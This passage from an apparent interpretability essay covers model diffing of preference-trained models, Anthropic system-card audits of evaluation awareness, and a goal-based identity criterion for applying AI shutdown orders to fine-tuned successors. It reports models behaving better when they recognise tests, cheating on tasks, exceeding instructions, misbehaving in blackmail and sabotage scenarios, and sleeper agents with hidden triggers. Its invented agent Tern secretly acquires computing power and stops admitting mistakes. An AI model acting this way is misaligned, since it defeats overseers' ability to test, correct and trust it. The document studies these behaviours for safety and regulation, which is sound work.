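Preference training, which teaches a model from judgements about which answers are better, is a more ordinary kind of fine-tuning. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, from June 2026, compares six versions of it on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Qwen3-4B-Instruct and SmolLM3-3B. All three were already chat models, so the "base" in each comparison is the public chat version. Training changed only small matrices added to the attention layers, a low-compute technique called LoRA.

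The researchers first trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, at every layer to predict which of two answers people preferred from the difference between the answers' activations. They took the layer where the probe did best, averaged its activations with those of the two neighbouring layers, and trained a crosscoder on the result.

Unlike the standard design, this crosscoder takes one activation per prompt, at the last token, so it compares the models before they start to answer. It also gives each model its own encoder and latent strengths. Two further changes encourage the models to share latents. An extra loss term rewards reconstructing each model's activations from the other model's latents, and 6 per cent of the dictionary is designated as shared.

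The study sorts latents by relative decoder norm into base-only, shared and aligned-only groups. It then divides the shared latents into preserved, amplified, attenuated (weakened) and redirected ones, partly by the angle between each latent's two decoder vectors. The table gives the probe's accuracy at its best layer next to the study's description of each method.

| Method | How it trains | Llama | Qwen | SmolLM | Reported effect on features |
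|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 84.4% | 89.0% | 76.6% | – |
| PPO | Reinforcement learning from a reward score | 84.7% | 89.0% | 76.6% | Largely preserves their geometry |
| SimPO | Pairs of better and worse answers, with no reference model | 84.6% | 89.1% | 76.6% | Largely preserves their geometry |
| GRPO | Reinforcement learning that compares several answers to one prompt | 94.6% | 94.8% | 81.8% | Shares features constructively and recruits a few strong ones |
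| KTO | Single answers labelled good or bad | 95.8% | 97.0% | 92.2% | Shares features constructively and adds some |
| DPO | Pairs of better and worse answers, with a reference model | 80.3% | 84.7% | 76.7% | Rotates shared features |
| ORPO | Ordinary fine-tuning plus a penalty that favours the better answer | 78.6% | 85.4% | 76.9% | Weakens shared features |

All six methods kept most of the base model's features, which fits the claim that fine-tuning reuses existing features. KTO and ORPO kept the most, but the probe became more accurate after KTO and less accurate after ORPO on Llama and Qwen. We therefore can't tell from the number of shared features whether the model still uses them in the same way. The study calls KTO's sharing "constructive" because preferences became easier to read from the activations. It attributes the drop in accuracy to rotation after DPO and to weakening after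 ORPO. Neither DPO nor ORPO lowered the probe's accuracy on SmolLM, so the effect depends on the model as well as the method.

Models whose preferences are easier for a probe to read don't necessarily behave better. On MT-Bench, a conversation test scored out of ten, ORPO cut Llama's average from 6.33 to 2.12 and Qwen's from 7.35 to 5.41. DPO also lowered the probe's accuracy on both models, but their test scores rose slightly, to 6.45 and 7.39. KTO, which had the best probes, barely changed the scores.

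The feature classes are doubtful. In 17 of the 18 runs, "aligned-only" begins at a relative decoder norm of 0.5, where the two models' decoder vectors are equally long. So a latent could count as exclusive to the aligned model if its vector there was 1 per cent longer. In the same 17 runs, the lower limit for "shared" is above its upper limit. The appendix lists the cut-offs for length but not for angle, so readers cannot check how far a vector had to turn to count as redirected.

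The dictionaries are also effectively very small. They have eight latents per activation dimension, but 94 to 97 per cent of the latents were dead by the end of training, leaving roughly 700 to 1,200 working latents in each crosscoder. About 200 to 225 of these are active on a typical prompt for each model. With such a large share active at once, a latent is unlikely to represent one clear concept. The study's separate SAEs had 4,096 latents and trained on only 200,000 tokens, or about 98 batches. The learning rate was supposed to rise over the first 100 batches, so training ended before it reached its full value.

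Other differences between the runs make the methods hard to compare. On Llama, the crosscoder for PPO covers layers 10 to 12 and the one for ORPO covers layers 24 to 26, so part of the contrast may come from depth. ORPO's learning rate was ten times that of DPO, KTO and SimPO, which could explain some of the damage it did. SimPO may have "preserved" the geometry partly because it changed the model very little. SimPO also trains on fixed pairs of answers, as DPO does, which conflicts with the study's suggestion that PPO and SimPO are gentler because both improve the model's answers step by step.

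The study included no patching or ablation experiments, and it presents its results as evidence about representations rather than causes. The contrast between the methods is a good hypothesis to test with larger dictionaries, the same layers and matched learning rates. The best-supported conclusion so far is that training methods with the same purpose can change a model's representations in quite different ways.

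### Diffs in developers' safety assessments

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) describes what the company believes was the first audit of a frontier model's internals before release. Part of the audit compared an early checkpoint from post-training (all the training after pretraining) with the final model. Anthropic trained an SAE on a post-training checkpoint and confirmed that its reconstruction error and sparsity stayed stable on other checkpoints. It then ranked the SAE's latents by how much their average activation had changed between the two on several sets of prompts.

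On tests designed to tempt the model into misbehaving, several of the ten largest increases were in features for fake or fictional content. One was active on false statements and promoted words such as "fake" and "suspicious". Another responded to machine-generated text, and a third to discussions of AI safety. Together, these increases suggested that the model had become more aware that it was being tested (evaluation awareness). In the same comparison, features changed little on pretraining documents. On ordinary chat questions, most of the large changes concerned the format of the conversation.

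A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in real use. To check this, Anthropic subtracted 14 directions related to fiction or testing, one at a time, while the model worked through 100 of these scenarios. Without steering, the model said it was being tested in over 80 per cent of them and never misbehaved. Subtracting any of the 14 directions made it mention testing less often, and subtracting some of them made it misbehave, in at most 9 per cent of scenarios. Ten random SAE directions of the same length produced no misbehaviour. The older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11 per cent of scenarios, so evaluation awareness probably explains some, but not all, of the newer model's improvement.

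Steering may exaggerate a feature's normal role, so Anthropic also looked at 1,000 unsteered responses from the early checkpoint. Among responses that didn't mention testing, the features predicted which were misaligned only slightly better than chance, so they seem to explain a small part of the natural variation in behaviour.

Anthropic thinks the model may have been able to recognise tests early in post-training, and that this recognition became more prominent later. If so, post-training amplified existing features or led the model to use them in new contexts, rather than adding them. Some other features became less active, including one for mystical and often harmful AI personas and one for jailbreaks that describe misaligned AIs. Anthropic reads these decreases as a sign of better alignment. The pattern is roughly the reverse of emergent misalignment, where narrow training made harmful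 personas more active.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 reports a repeat of the diff, with less clear results. Features for storytelling became more active on scenarios involving blackmail and sabotage, and a feature for refusing harmful instructions became less active on the blackmail scenarios. Anthropic suggests that the model may increasingly have treated the scenarios as stories or role play, but calls the significance of the changes unclear. The model may instead have lost some of its reluctance to do harm. Changes in average activation are consistent with both readings, so distinguishing them requires follow-up experiments like those on Sonnet 4.5.

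For the Claude Mythos Preview system card, published in April 2026, Anthropic's researchers had both the pretrained model and the final model continue transcripts that ended just before a misaligned action. The final model was more likely to cheat on tasks or exceed its instructions, and somewhat less likely to deceive or do something destructive. The researchers found it hard to attribute these changes to particular features. The effect of steering with a given feature often changed during post-training, and a feature's effect on behaviour had no clear relationship to the change in its activation. In some cases they learned more by searching the training data for phrases and commands that appeared in the misbehaviour.

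A feature can keep its direction, strength and contexts while later layers learn to respond to it differently. None of the six kinds of change covers this, and a crosscoder on one layer would show the feature as a perfectly shared latent. To notice the change, an auditor would have to steer both models with the feature and compare the effects. This matters especially when the feature is used as evidence that a goal has survived fine-tuning.

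Anthropic's later system cards rely on a wider set of tools. The Claude Opus 4.6 card lists SAE features, attribution graphs, which map how features influence one another, and activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about activations. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5's internals largely distinguish tests from real use, though this has so far had only modest effects on behaviour. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 has a section on analyses of model internals, but its table of contents has no heading for model diffing, so diffing does not seem to have become a fixed part of these assessments.

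### How far the reuse claim holds

There is good evidence that brief, narrow fine-tuning reuses features the model already had. In studies of emergent misalignment, researchers found the relevant directions before the harmful training, steered the original model with them, and got similar results in several model families. There is much less evidence of reuse in long post-training, especially with large amounts of reinforcement learning. Most of the diffs that support reuse also depend on a dictionary with few or no features unique to the fine-tuned model.

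The claim is also hard to refute. A model pretrained on a large part of the internet probably has some representation of almost any concept, so someone can nearly always argue that a "new" feature was already there in a weaker form. Failing to steer the base model doesn't prove the feature was absent, as the earlier backtracking experiment showed.

It may be more useful to ask how much of the change in behaviour existing features can explain. In the experiments described earlier, steering the original model recovered only part of what training had added. The rest could come from new features or from changes in when and how the model uses old ones, and the experiments don't show how much comes from each.

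### Little is known about removed features

Researchers mostly look for what fine-tuning adds, because new dangers are more urgent to find than missing concepts. For example, the OpenAI study ranked latents by how much they increased. Counts of lost features are also unreliable, since the L1 crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B marked far more latents as base-only than the BatchTopK version did. Most of the extras were probably artefacts, but BatchTopK's bias toward shared latents could also hide real losses.

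The decreases in Anthropic's system cards are the closest thing to evidence of removal in a large commercial model. A feature for AI self-reflection became less active in Sonnet 4.5 on questions about its opinions, and a similar feature became less active in Opus 4.5 on the blackmail scenarios. But a lower average on one set of prompts shows only that the model used the feature less on those prompts, and the feature might be just as active as before on other text.

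Retraining misaligned models gives another reason to doubt that features disappear easily. Wang and colleagues took a model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and retrained it for 35 steps of four good examples each. Its misalignment score fell to 0.5 per cent with correct health advice and 0.1 per cent with secure code. But even after longer retraining, the model retrained on health advice was more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. The health advice seems to have suppressed the broad misbehaviour without fully undoing the original training.

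To show that fine-tuning removed a feature, a researcher would need to rule out that the feature is merely inactive. They could run the fine-tuned model on text that strongly activated the feature in the base model. They could also add the feature's direction from the base model to the fine-tuned model's activations. If this restores the old behaviour, the later layers can still use the feature, and fine-tuning has probably only silenced it. A third test is to retrain the model briefly on the old behaviour and see whether it learns faster than a similar model that never had the feature. This matters because a jailbreak or further training might bring a silenced feature back.

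## Stating an identity criterion in terms of preserved goals inside the network

A list of kept, silenced and reused features doesn't settle whether a fine-tuned model is still the same agent. That takes an identity criterion, a rule for when a model and a later or altered model count as the same agent. The criterion below is a construction from existing parts, and nobody seems to have proposed it in this form:

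*A fine-tuned model is the same agent as the model it descends from if enough of the original's goal-relevant internals are still present, are active in the same situations, have the same effect on choices and have nothing new overriding them.*

Goal-relevant internals are the features or mechanisms inside a model that affect which outcomes it pursues when they are changed. To apply the rule, a researcher finds them in the original model, checks each one in the fine-tuned model, and combines the results into a score.

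### Why a shutdown rule needs a criterion

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, asked what goals an AI system would need in order to accept correction from its programmers. They studied an agent with a shutdown button. The agent should shut down when somebody presses the button, should not prevent or cause the press, and should otherwise pursue its normal goal. Any subagents or successors it creates should also obey shutdown commands. None of the designs they examined met all these conditions.

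Their paper is about the agent's own incentives, but a regulator who orders a shutdown has a similar problem with successors. The order has to cover more than one exact set of weights, or the developer can escape it with a few minutes of fine-tuning. But it shouldn't cover everything anyone ever trains from those weights, because that would include models whose goals later training has replaced.

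In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that the law will have to identify AI agents by their goals, because a penalty deters an agent only if it obstructs something that agent is pursuing. They argue that what counts as shutting down an agent also depends on its goals. If every running copy of a model shares one set of goals, ending a single conversation doesn't shut the agent down, because the other copies carry on, but if each conversation has its own goals, ending it may shut that agent down completely.

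They propose counting agents by looking for "coherent bundles of beliefs and desires". Their test is behaviourist, meaning that it depends only on whether a group of AI systems acts as if it were rationally pursuing goals. They admit that behaviour can mislead, but they rely on it because researchers know so little about what happens inside the models. A criterion based on internals is meant to supply that missing evidence.

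### From psychological continuity to goals

Both approaches come from John Locke's view that a person's identity over time depends on consciousness and memory rather than on the body. *Against Coercion* (2026) describes the modern version, psychological continuity, as the view that a person persists through the continuity of psychological characteristics, provided that the right kind of causal mechanism supports it. The main rival view, that a person persists as long as the body or brain does, is hard to apply to a language model because one conversation may run on chips in several data centres.

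In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit distinguishes psychological connectedness from psychological continuity. Connectedness comes in degrees and consists of direct links, such as remembering an experience, acting on an earlier intention or still having an earlier desire. Continuity is a chain of such links in which each stage is strongly connected to the next, even if the first and last stages have little in common. The score described below measures connectedness, and continuity comes up again in the discussion of many rounds of fine-tuning.

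The nearest published criterion for AI systems is in Yoshizawa and Kanai's *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026), which describes a "functional self" with four components: attributing things to oneself, autobiographical memory, a self-model with beliefs, and goals. Two systems have the same functional self to the degree that these contents are similar and play similar causal roles. Yoshizawa and Kanai say they don't yet know how to measure this similarity or weigh one memory or commitment against another.

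The goal-based criterion differs from Yoshizawa and Kanai's in two ways. First, it leaves out memory, which they place mainly in external files and the current context rather than in the weights. On their account, a new agent with the old persona but none of the old memories is a different self. That would work poorly for a shutdown rule, because a developer could escape the order by deleting a memory file. Second, the goal-based criterion requires descent from the original, whereas their account ignores causal history and would count two agents that arrived at equivalent contents separately as the same self. The descent requirement is there because an order against one company's model should not automatically cover an unrelated model with the same goals.

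### Step one: finding what drives the original's choices

This step assumes that models have goal-relevant internals. Evidence for this has grown quickly in 2026, though most of it concerns small tasks or single directions.

Some of the evidence shows only that a model's activations contain information about goals. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) used probes on a language model moving through a grid towards a target. The probes could decode a rough map from its activations, including its own position and the target's, and plans several moves long. But *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) found in a similar grid world that editing these kinds of representations, even highly decodable ones, redirected the model much less than editing its written reasoning. A probe result alone is therefore not enough to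 put a feature on the list.

Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, provide causal evidence. They gave a 32-billion-parameter coding model a list of small tasks, such as checking whether a word is a palindrome, and found an internal state that represented the next task before the model began to write it. This state was in the outputs of 122 attention heads (the separate units within an attention layer). Three tokens before the code for a task began, a description generated from these outputs was right over 90 per cent of the time. When the researchers transplanted the outputs from a Python program into a C++ program, the model usually carried out the same task in C++, with different code. The state therefore represents the task without specifying the code for it.

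However, the model keeps rereading these goals from the prompt rather than storing them. When the researchers changed what a larger set of 250 heads read from the task description, the model switched to the substituted task about 94 per cent of the time. Fine-tuning could leave this mechanism intact without preserving any particular goal, much as two people can both be good at following instructions but want different things. Step one therefore has to test for standing preferences, which affect choices when the prompt contains no particular request.

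Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, come closest to this. They repeatedly had Google's Gemma-3-27B choose between two tasks. From these choices they calculated a utility, or degree of preference, for each task, and trained a linear probe to predict the utilities from the model's activations. On new tasks, the predictions correlated with the measured utilities at about 0.87. They then added the probe's direction to the activations for one task and subtracted it from those for the other. Varying the strength changed the probability of choosing the steered task from about 0.01 to about 0.99. A random direction had no effect.

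The direction tracks how much the model favours something, but what it favours can change. With the normal assistant persona, the probe scored harmless tasks 4.52 points above harmful ones. With a prompt for an evil persona, it scored harmful tasks 1.15 points higher. Treating the direction itself as the goal would imply that the two personas have the same goal, so the list from step one has to record which outcomes each feature favours, and in which situations.

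This evidence also has limits. Steering with the direction didn't work in the larger Qwen model the team also tested. The direction isn't unique, since several probes at right angles to one another tracked preferences on tasks like those used in training. A probe trained on the ordinary Qwen assistant barely tracked the preferences of a version fine-tuned to be a sadist. Fine-tuning may have moved that model's preferences to a different representation.

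Personas are another candidate. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) call persona vectors "gateway features" because moving along one of these directions changes a model's behaviour across many unrelated subjects. The toxic persona latent in GPT-4o is an example. In a small experiment, they took a conversation in which a model had begun to present itself as a conscious being, and edited only the stored activations from its earlier replies. They then asked each version ten times who it was. The unedited model always called itself a "ghost in the machine", while the edited one always called itself a language model. A model's preferences can therefore shift within a single conversation, so researchers should repeat step one under the default persona and any others that the model readily adopts.

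In practice, step one could go as follows:

1. Measure the original's choices over a wide range of outcomes, with several personas and without instructions that settle the choice.
2. Find latents and directions that predict those choices.
3. Keep the ones that change the choices when a researcher adds or removes them, using strengths that occur on real inputs.
4. Record which outcomes each one favours and the situations in which it is active.

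The list will be incomplete, as Diff Mining's was for the model with 52 hidden biases.

### Step two: checking each feature in the fine-tuned model

Each feature on the list has to meet four conditions.

**Presence** means that the fine-tuned model still represents the feature. A relative decoder norm near 0.5 suggests this, as long as the two decoder vectors account for the feature in both models. The feature can still count as present if fine-tuning has rotated its direction.

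For a goal to count as preserved, its feature must be active on the same inputs in both models, as measured separately in each model. If an aversion to deception is now active only when the user mentions an audit, it has changed, even if the feature's direction hasn't.

**Same effect.** Steering each model with its own version of the feature changes both models' choices in the same way and by a similar amount. A crosscoder can help even if a probe found the feature. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* translated a sycophancy direction from Llama into Qwen. It found the shared latents whose Llama vectors were most similar to that direction, then took a weighted average of their Qwen vectors. The translated direction made Qwen sycophantic in much the same way, although no single latent had a cosine similarity above 0.38 with the original direction.

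The **no override** condition requires that the fine-tuned model still act on the feature when it is active. A sleeper agent may keep every feature for being helpful and still turn hostile when a trigger appears. To test for this, a researcher can compare how often each model's choices follow the feature, then remove the latents that only the fine-tuned model has. If the old choices return, something new was overriding the feature. If they don't, later layers may have stopped responding to it. Yoshizawa and Kanai describe a similar case, in which an agent keeps its memories but no longer uses them in decisions, and conclude that the old self is gone.

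### Why a crosscoder can't test for the same situations

A crosscoder computes one strength per latent from both models' contributions. When these are summed, the strength on a token is 4 whether each model contributes 2 or the base model contributes 4 and the fine-tuned model nothing. In the second case, the crosscoder still adds the feature to both reconstructions, although only the base model was using it. The version in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* averages the contributions, which gives 2 in both cases and hides the same difference.

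If the two models often diverge like this, training may create an extra exclusive latent instead, as in the earlier case of refusal on medical questions. The swap readout gives a separate reading for each model, but it relies on the two being nearly identical.

Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE*, designed a dictionary that can read one model at a time. Each model has its own encoder, so a latent has two strengths instead of one:

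fⱼ = ReLU(eⱼ · (h − c) + bⱼ) for the base model

f′ⱼ = ReLU(e′ⱼ · (h′ − c′) + b′ⱼ) for the fine-tuned model.

The paper's method works for any number of models, but this description uses two. For half of the time during training, the method selects the active latents using both models. It rescales each model's list of latent strengths to the same overall magnitude, adds the lists and keeps the latents with the highest totals. For the other half, it uses the strengths from just one model, picked at random. Each decoder is also trained to reconstruct its own model's activations from the other model's strengths, which encourages a given latent, such as number 500, to mean the same thing in both models. After training, a researcher can run one model's activations through its own encoder without using the other model.

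Ognev and colleagues trained SharedSAE on four base models from different families, each with about a billion parameters. Given one model at a time, SharedSAE explained an average of 80.3 per cent of the variance, compared with 83.1 per cent for separate SAEs. SPARC, an earlier shared dictionary, explained 73.2 per cent when latents were selected jointly for all the models, but 61.3 per cent when they were selected separately for each. SPARC's correlations between models were stronger than SharedSAE's under joint selection but weaker under separate selection. The researchers explain that joint selection makes models appear to agree because it activates the same latents in all of them.

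SharedSAE can also add a new model later by training only that model's encoder, decoder and offsets, leaving the dictionary unchanged. A regulator could therefore build a dictionary for the original model, label the goal-relevant latents once and attach each fine-tuned version as it appeared.

This would need checking, because the training rewards agreement. The new encoder learns partly from the latents that the original models select. If fine-tuning had removed an aversion to deception, the encoder might still learn to activate that latent whenever the text was about deception, because this helps with reconstruction, and the feature would look preserved. As a control, researchers could attach a model organism whose goals they had deliberately changed and confirm that it fails the test. They could also train an SAE on the original alone and apply it to both models. That training doesn't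 reward agreement between the models, but the SAE can miss a feature whose direction has rotated.

The measure of overlap matters as well. Ognev and colleagues calculate how many models effectively use a latent from n and n′, the number of tokens on which each model selects it:

(n + n′)² / (n² + n′²).

If each model activates a latent on 100 tokens, the result is 2, the highest possible value for two models, even if the two sets of tokens don't overlap. For the identity criterion, a better measure is the number of tokens on which both models activate the latent, divided by the number on which at least one does. This would be zero if the sets don't overlap.

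### Step three: weights and a threshold

Some goals affect nearly everything a model does and others hardly matter, so each feature needs a weight. A natural choice is the share of the original's choices that change when a researcher removes the feature. If wᵢ is the weight of feature i, with all weights adding up to 1, and pᵢ is how well the feature survived, from 0 to 1, the score is

S = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …

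Setting pᵢ to the lowest of the four condition scores works better than averaging them. An average would be too generous, because a feature that is fully present but always overridden would still get 0.75.

Removing a feature can understate its importance if another feature can take over its role. When Sen Sharma and colleagues stopped their 122 heads from reading the task, the model still did it almost as well, and performance fell sharply only when they blocked 250. Researchers should therefore remove related features together as well as one at a time. Resisting oversight and other goals that matter only in rare situations will also get tiny weights unless the test includes enough of those situations. A regulator might require a few features tied to such goals to pass on their own, whatever the total.

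Measurements can guide the threshold. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026), which compares agents by behaviour, counts a difference as drift only if it exceeds the variation between repeated runs of the same agent. Similarly, one could fine-tune the original several times on harmless data and measure how far the score falls. Model organisms with deliberately replaced goals would show how low it goes when the agent has changed. The threshold belongs somewhere between the two, but where exactly is a policy decision, because lowering it brings more harmless models under the order and raising it lets more dangerous ones escape.

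### An invented example

This example is invented, including its numbers. A freight company runs an agent called Tern, and a regulator orders the company to shut Tern down because the agent secretly acquired computing power. The company fine-tunes Tern for a week and releases the result as Tern-2.

In step one, researchers find four goal-relevant features in Tern. Removing them one at a time changes 16, 12, 8 and 4 per cent of its test choices. Dividing by the total of 40 gives weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Step two produces these results:

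| Feature | Weight | Presence | Same situations | Same effect | No override | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finishing the assigned task | 0.4 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Gaining computing power | 0.3 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Avoiding harm to people | 0.2 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Admitting mistakes | 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The 0.95 in the top row means that the task feature was active in both models on 95 per cent of the test passages where it was active in at least one. The 0.90 next to it compares the effect of steering with the feature in the two models. Adding the feature raised the share of choices in favour of finishing the task from 50 to 90 per cent in Tern, an increase of 40 points, and from 50 to 86 per cent in Tern-2, an increase of 36 points, and 36/40 is 0.90.

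In the bottom row, Tern admitted a mistake 90 per cent of the time when the relevant feature was active, and Tern-2 did so 18 per cent of the time. Removing one latent found only in Tern-2 brought the admissions back, so fine-tuning had added something that overrides the old feature.

For step three, suppose that harmless fine-tunes of Tern scored at least 0.90 and versions with replaced goals scored at most 0.60. The regulator sets the threshold halfway between, at 0.75. Tern-2's score is

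0.4 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.81.

Tern-2 therefore counts as the same agent, and the order still applies. But this result depends on the researchers' choices. Equal weights would give a score of 0.70, and multiplying the scores for the four conditions instead of taking the lowest would give 0.72. Both are below the threshold of 0.75, although the regulator would have to recalibrate it after either change. It would be wise to settle on the formula before anyone sees the results.

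The score also doesn't reflect goals that Tern-2 has gained, unless they override old ones. Researchers can check for new goals by starting from Tern-2's features and looking for them in Tern. For a shutdown order, the original direction, from Tern to Tern-2, matters more, because an agent that still pursues every goal it was shut down for shouldn't escape the order by gaining another.

### Small changes add up

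Identity is transitive, unlike similarity. If A is the same agent as B, and B is the same agent as C, then A is the same agent as C. In the eighteenth century, Thomas Reid used this to object to Locke's view that memory makes someone the same person over time. He described a general who remembers his deeds as a young officer but not being flogged as a boy, although the young officer did remember the flogging. On Locke's view, the general is the same person as the officer and the officer is the same person as the boy, but the general isn't the same person as the boy, which violates transitivity.

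Fine-tuning creates the same problem. Suppose each round preserves 95 per cent of whatever remains of the original's weighted goals, and nothing lost ever comes back. After n rounds, 0.95ⁿ is left:

| Rounds of fine-tuning | Share of the original's goals left |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 77% |
| 6 | 74% |
| 13 | 51% |
| 14 | 49% |
| 45 | 10% |

Each model easily passes a threshold of 0.75 when compared with the one before it. The sixth fails when compared with the original, and less than half is left by the fourteenth. If passing the test meant identity, the sixth model would be both the same agent as the original and a different one. Arbel and colleagues raise this as the Ship of Theseus problem, after the ship whose planks are replaced one by one, and note that appealing to psychological continuity doesn't settle how much change an agent can survive.

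One reply is to compare every model with the original. The order then covers the first five models but not the sixth. This rule is clear and stops drift from going unnoticed, but it requires someone to keep the original's weights. It also doesn't establish that two descendants are the same agent as each other. Both could match the original but not each other if each kept 80 per cent of the original's goals but lost a different part, so that they shared only 60 per cent of those goals.

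Another option is to treat continuity as a matter of degree instead of a yes-or-no question, as Yoshizawa and Kanai do. Parfit also thought that the psychological relations matter more than identity itself. Treating continuity this way fits the measurements best, but a regulator still has to decide whether to switch a model off. The consequences could vary with the score, for example shutdown above 0.75 and regular inspections between 0.5 and 0.75.

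The remaining option is to define a lineage, where two models belong to the same lineage if a chain of fine-tunes connects them and every link passes the test. Chains can be joined end to end, so this definition avoids the contradiction. It resembles Parfit's definition of continuity, and it also fits the concern that Soares and colleagues had about successors. But a lineage can include a model that retains almost nothing of the original, such as the forty-fifth in the table.

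For a shutdown rule, I think a combination of lineage and anchoring works best.

The order would cover every model in the lineage by default, and the developer could exempt a later model by showing that its score against the original had fallen below the threshold. Uncertain measurements would then count against the developer, who has the best access to the models.

### One original, two descendants

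Suppose the freight company fine-tunes Tern twice, once for shipping and once for warehouses, and both versions score 0.81. If each is the same agent as Tern, they must be the same agent as each other. Yet one can be running while the other is switched off. Neither anchoring nor a lineage requirement helps, since both versions pass and both descend from Tern.

Some philosophers respond that psychological continuity preserves identity only if it doesn't branch. That condition would be absurd in a shutdown rule, because a developer could void the order by making a second copy. Yoshizawa and Kanai give a more useful answer by separating a functional self from its realisations. On their account, two fresh copies share one self but are still two systems, and they become less alike as their experiences differ. "The same agent" then describes a kind of agent that can exist in several places, as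 two printed copies can be the same novel. A shutdown order would therefore cover every copy that meets the identity criterion.

That is enough for shutdown, but not for every purpose. If Tern had owed somebody money, we would still have to decide which descendant should pay. The copies may also want different outcomes. Arbel and colleagues point out that some goals are indexical, meaning that they refer to the agent who has them. An agent that wants to be the one who helps the user doesn't get what it wants when its twin helps instead. Two copies could therefore have identical goal features, and score 1 against each other, but still compete for the same job.

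## Testing the criterion on hard cases and against rival criteria

The Tern example assumed that researchers had found the right features and measured them accurately. Both are harder in real models. Some rival criteria avoid these problems because they don't involve looking at goals inside the network.

### Old features in new use

Emergent misalignment is an awkward case because the harmful persona exists before the harmful training. The misaligned model would count as the same agent as the original if we compared only which features each model has, but as a different agent if we compared when those features are active.

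Suppose the persona's latent is active on 20 tokens of a sample in the original model, and on those 20 plus another 180 after fine-tuning. The latent scores 1 for presence but 20/200, or 0.10, for being active in the same situations. The criterion takes the lowest of the four condition scores, so the latent scores at most 0.10 overall and has clearly changed.

That may not be enough to change the overall verdict. Features are weighted by their effect on the original model's choices, so a persona that the original rarely adopts gets little weight. The score depends mostly on the features that used to guide the model, such as an aversion to harm. If training has suppressed or overridden them, the score falls. If they still guide the model's answers to most questions, the score may stay high even though the model gives dangerous advice on the rest. Running the comparison in reverse helps reveal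 the change, because the persona has a large weight in the fine-tuned model and a poor match in the original.

A jailbreak can activate the same persona without any training, and it would be odd to say that a prompt had created a new agent. Comparing both models on the same inputs, including jailbreaks, answers this objection, because a jailbreak changes only the input, while fine-tuning changes how the model responds to an ordinary question.

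### Same behaviour, rearranged internals

Networks can do the same job in different ways. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) shows mathematically that deep linear networks can compute the same function with different internal representations. In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) found such differences among ten training runs of a language model that differed only in their random seed. One run needed only a single attention head to carry the answer to a test task and another needed five, although both models got at least 97 per cent of the answers right.

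A missing direction therefore doesn't prove that a goal is gone. The dictionary can also mislead even when the direction is present. Shi and colleagues describe a test with known features in which some latents had nearly the right direction but never activated when their feature was present. This happened to 2 of 22 features in a well-trained dictionary and to as many as 17 in a degraded one. An auditor relying on those latents would wrongly conclude that the features were no longer active.

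Fine-tuned models are an easier case than separately trained ones because they start from the original's weights, and the criterion already allows for rotated directions. If researchers can't match the features at all, a method from Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, may help. It tests whether two models use the same algorithm without describing the algorithm:

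1. Make variants of each model by altering components that don't affect its performance on a task.
2. Check whether each model's representations are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the other model.
3. Repeat this with many variants. If both models use the same algorithm, neither should resemble its own variants more than it resembles the other model.

The score is 1 if the models pass this test perfectly and 0 if each is always closer to its own variants. Sun and Toneva tried it on six hand-built ways of checking whether ten numbers are a permutation of 1 to 10. The four that sorted the numbers averaged 0.43 with one another and 0.01 with the two that counted them. On a language task, models averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 across the two. But the method needs a defined task and a list of the components that matter for it, which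 researchers rarely have for a standing goal. Two agents could also use the same planning algorithm to pursue opposite goals.

Even a single network may have more than one correct description. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examines a tiny network that computes exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Many different circuits reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly, and each circuit had several valid interpretations. Researchers therefore have to decide how loosely to define "the same mechanism". A very loose definition would reduce the criterion to a test of behaviour. To avoid this, the criterion has to require that each model have an internal state that researchers can change with a predictable effect on the model's choices.

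### A new dictionary can change the score

The features on the list also depend on how researchers trained the dictionary. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on identical data in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both closely matched those of the same latent in the other SAE. The 30 per cent overlap mentioned earlier was between dictionaries of 131,000 latents for Llama 3 8B. Dictionaries of about 33,000 latents for Pythia 160M had an overlap of 42 per cent. Even across nine Pythia dictionaries, about 35 per cent of latents appeared in only one. Many of these had clear meanings, so a convincing label doesn't show that a latent would reappear in another training run.

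Later work suggests that larger dictionaries are less repeatable. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) found matches in a second run for 91.8 per cent of latents in a dictionary of 512, but for only 54.5 per cent in a dictionary of 32,768. The larger dictionary also allowed twice as many active latents, which may explain part of the drop. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) studied transcoders, which are dictionaries that model what an MLP computes. Only about 22,000 of the million features in one transcoder were stable across seeds.

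This could easily change a verdict. Tern-2 scored 0.81 against a threshold of 0.75. If another dictionary had no latent for finishing the assigned task, the score from the other three features would be 0.45/0.6, or 0.75, which is exactly the threshold. If it had no latent for admitting mistakes, the score would be 0.79/0.9, or about 0.88.

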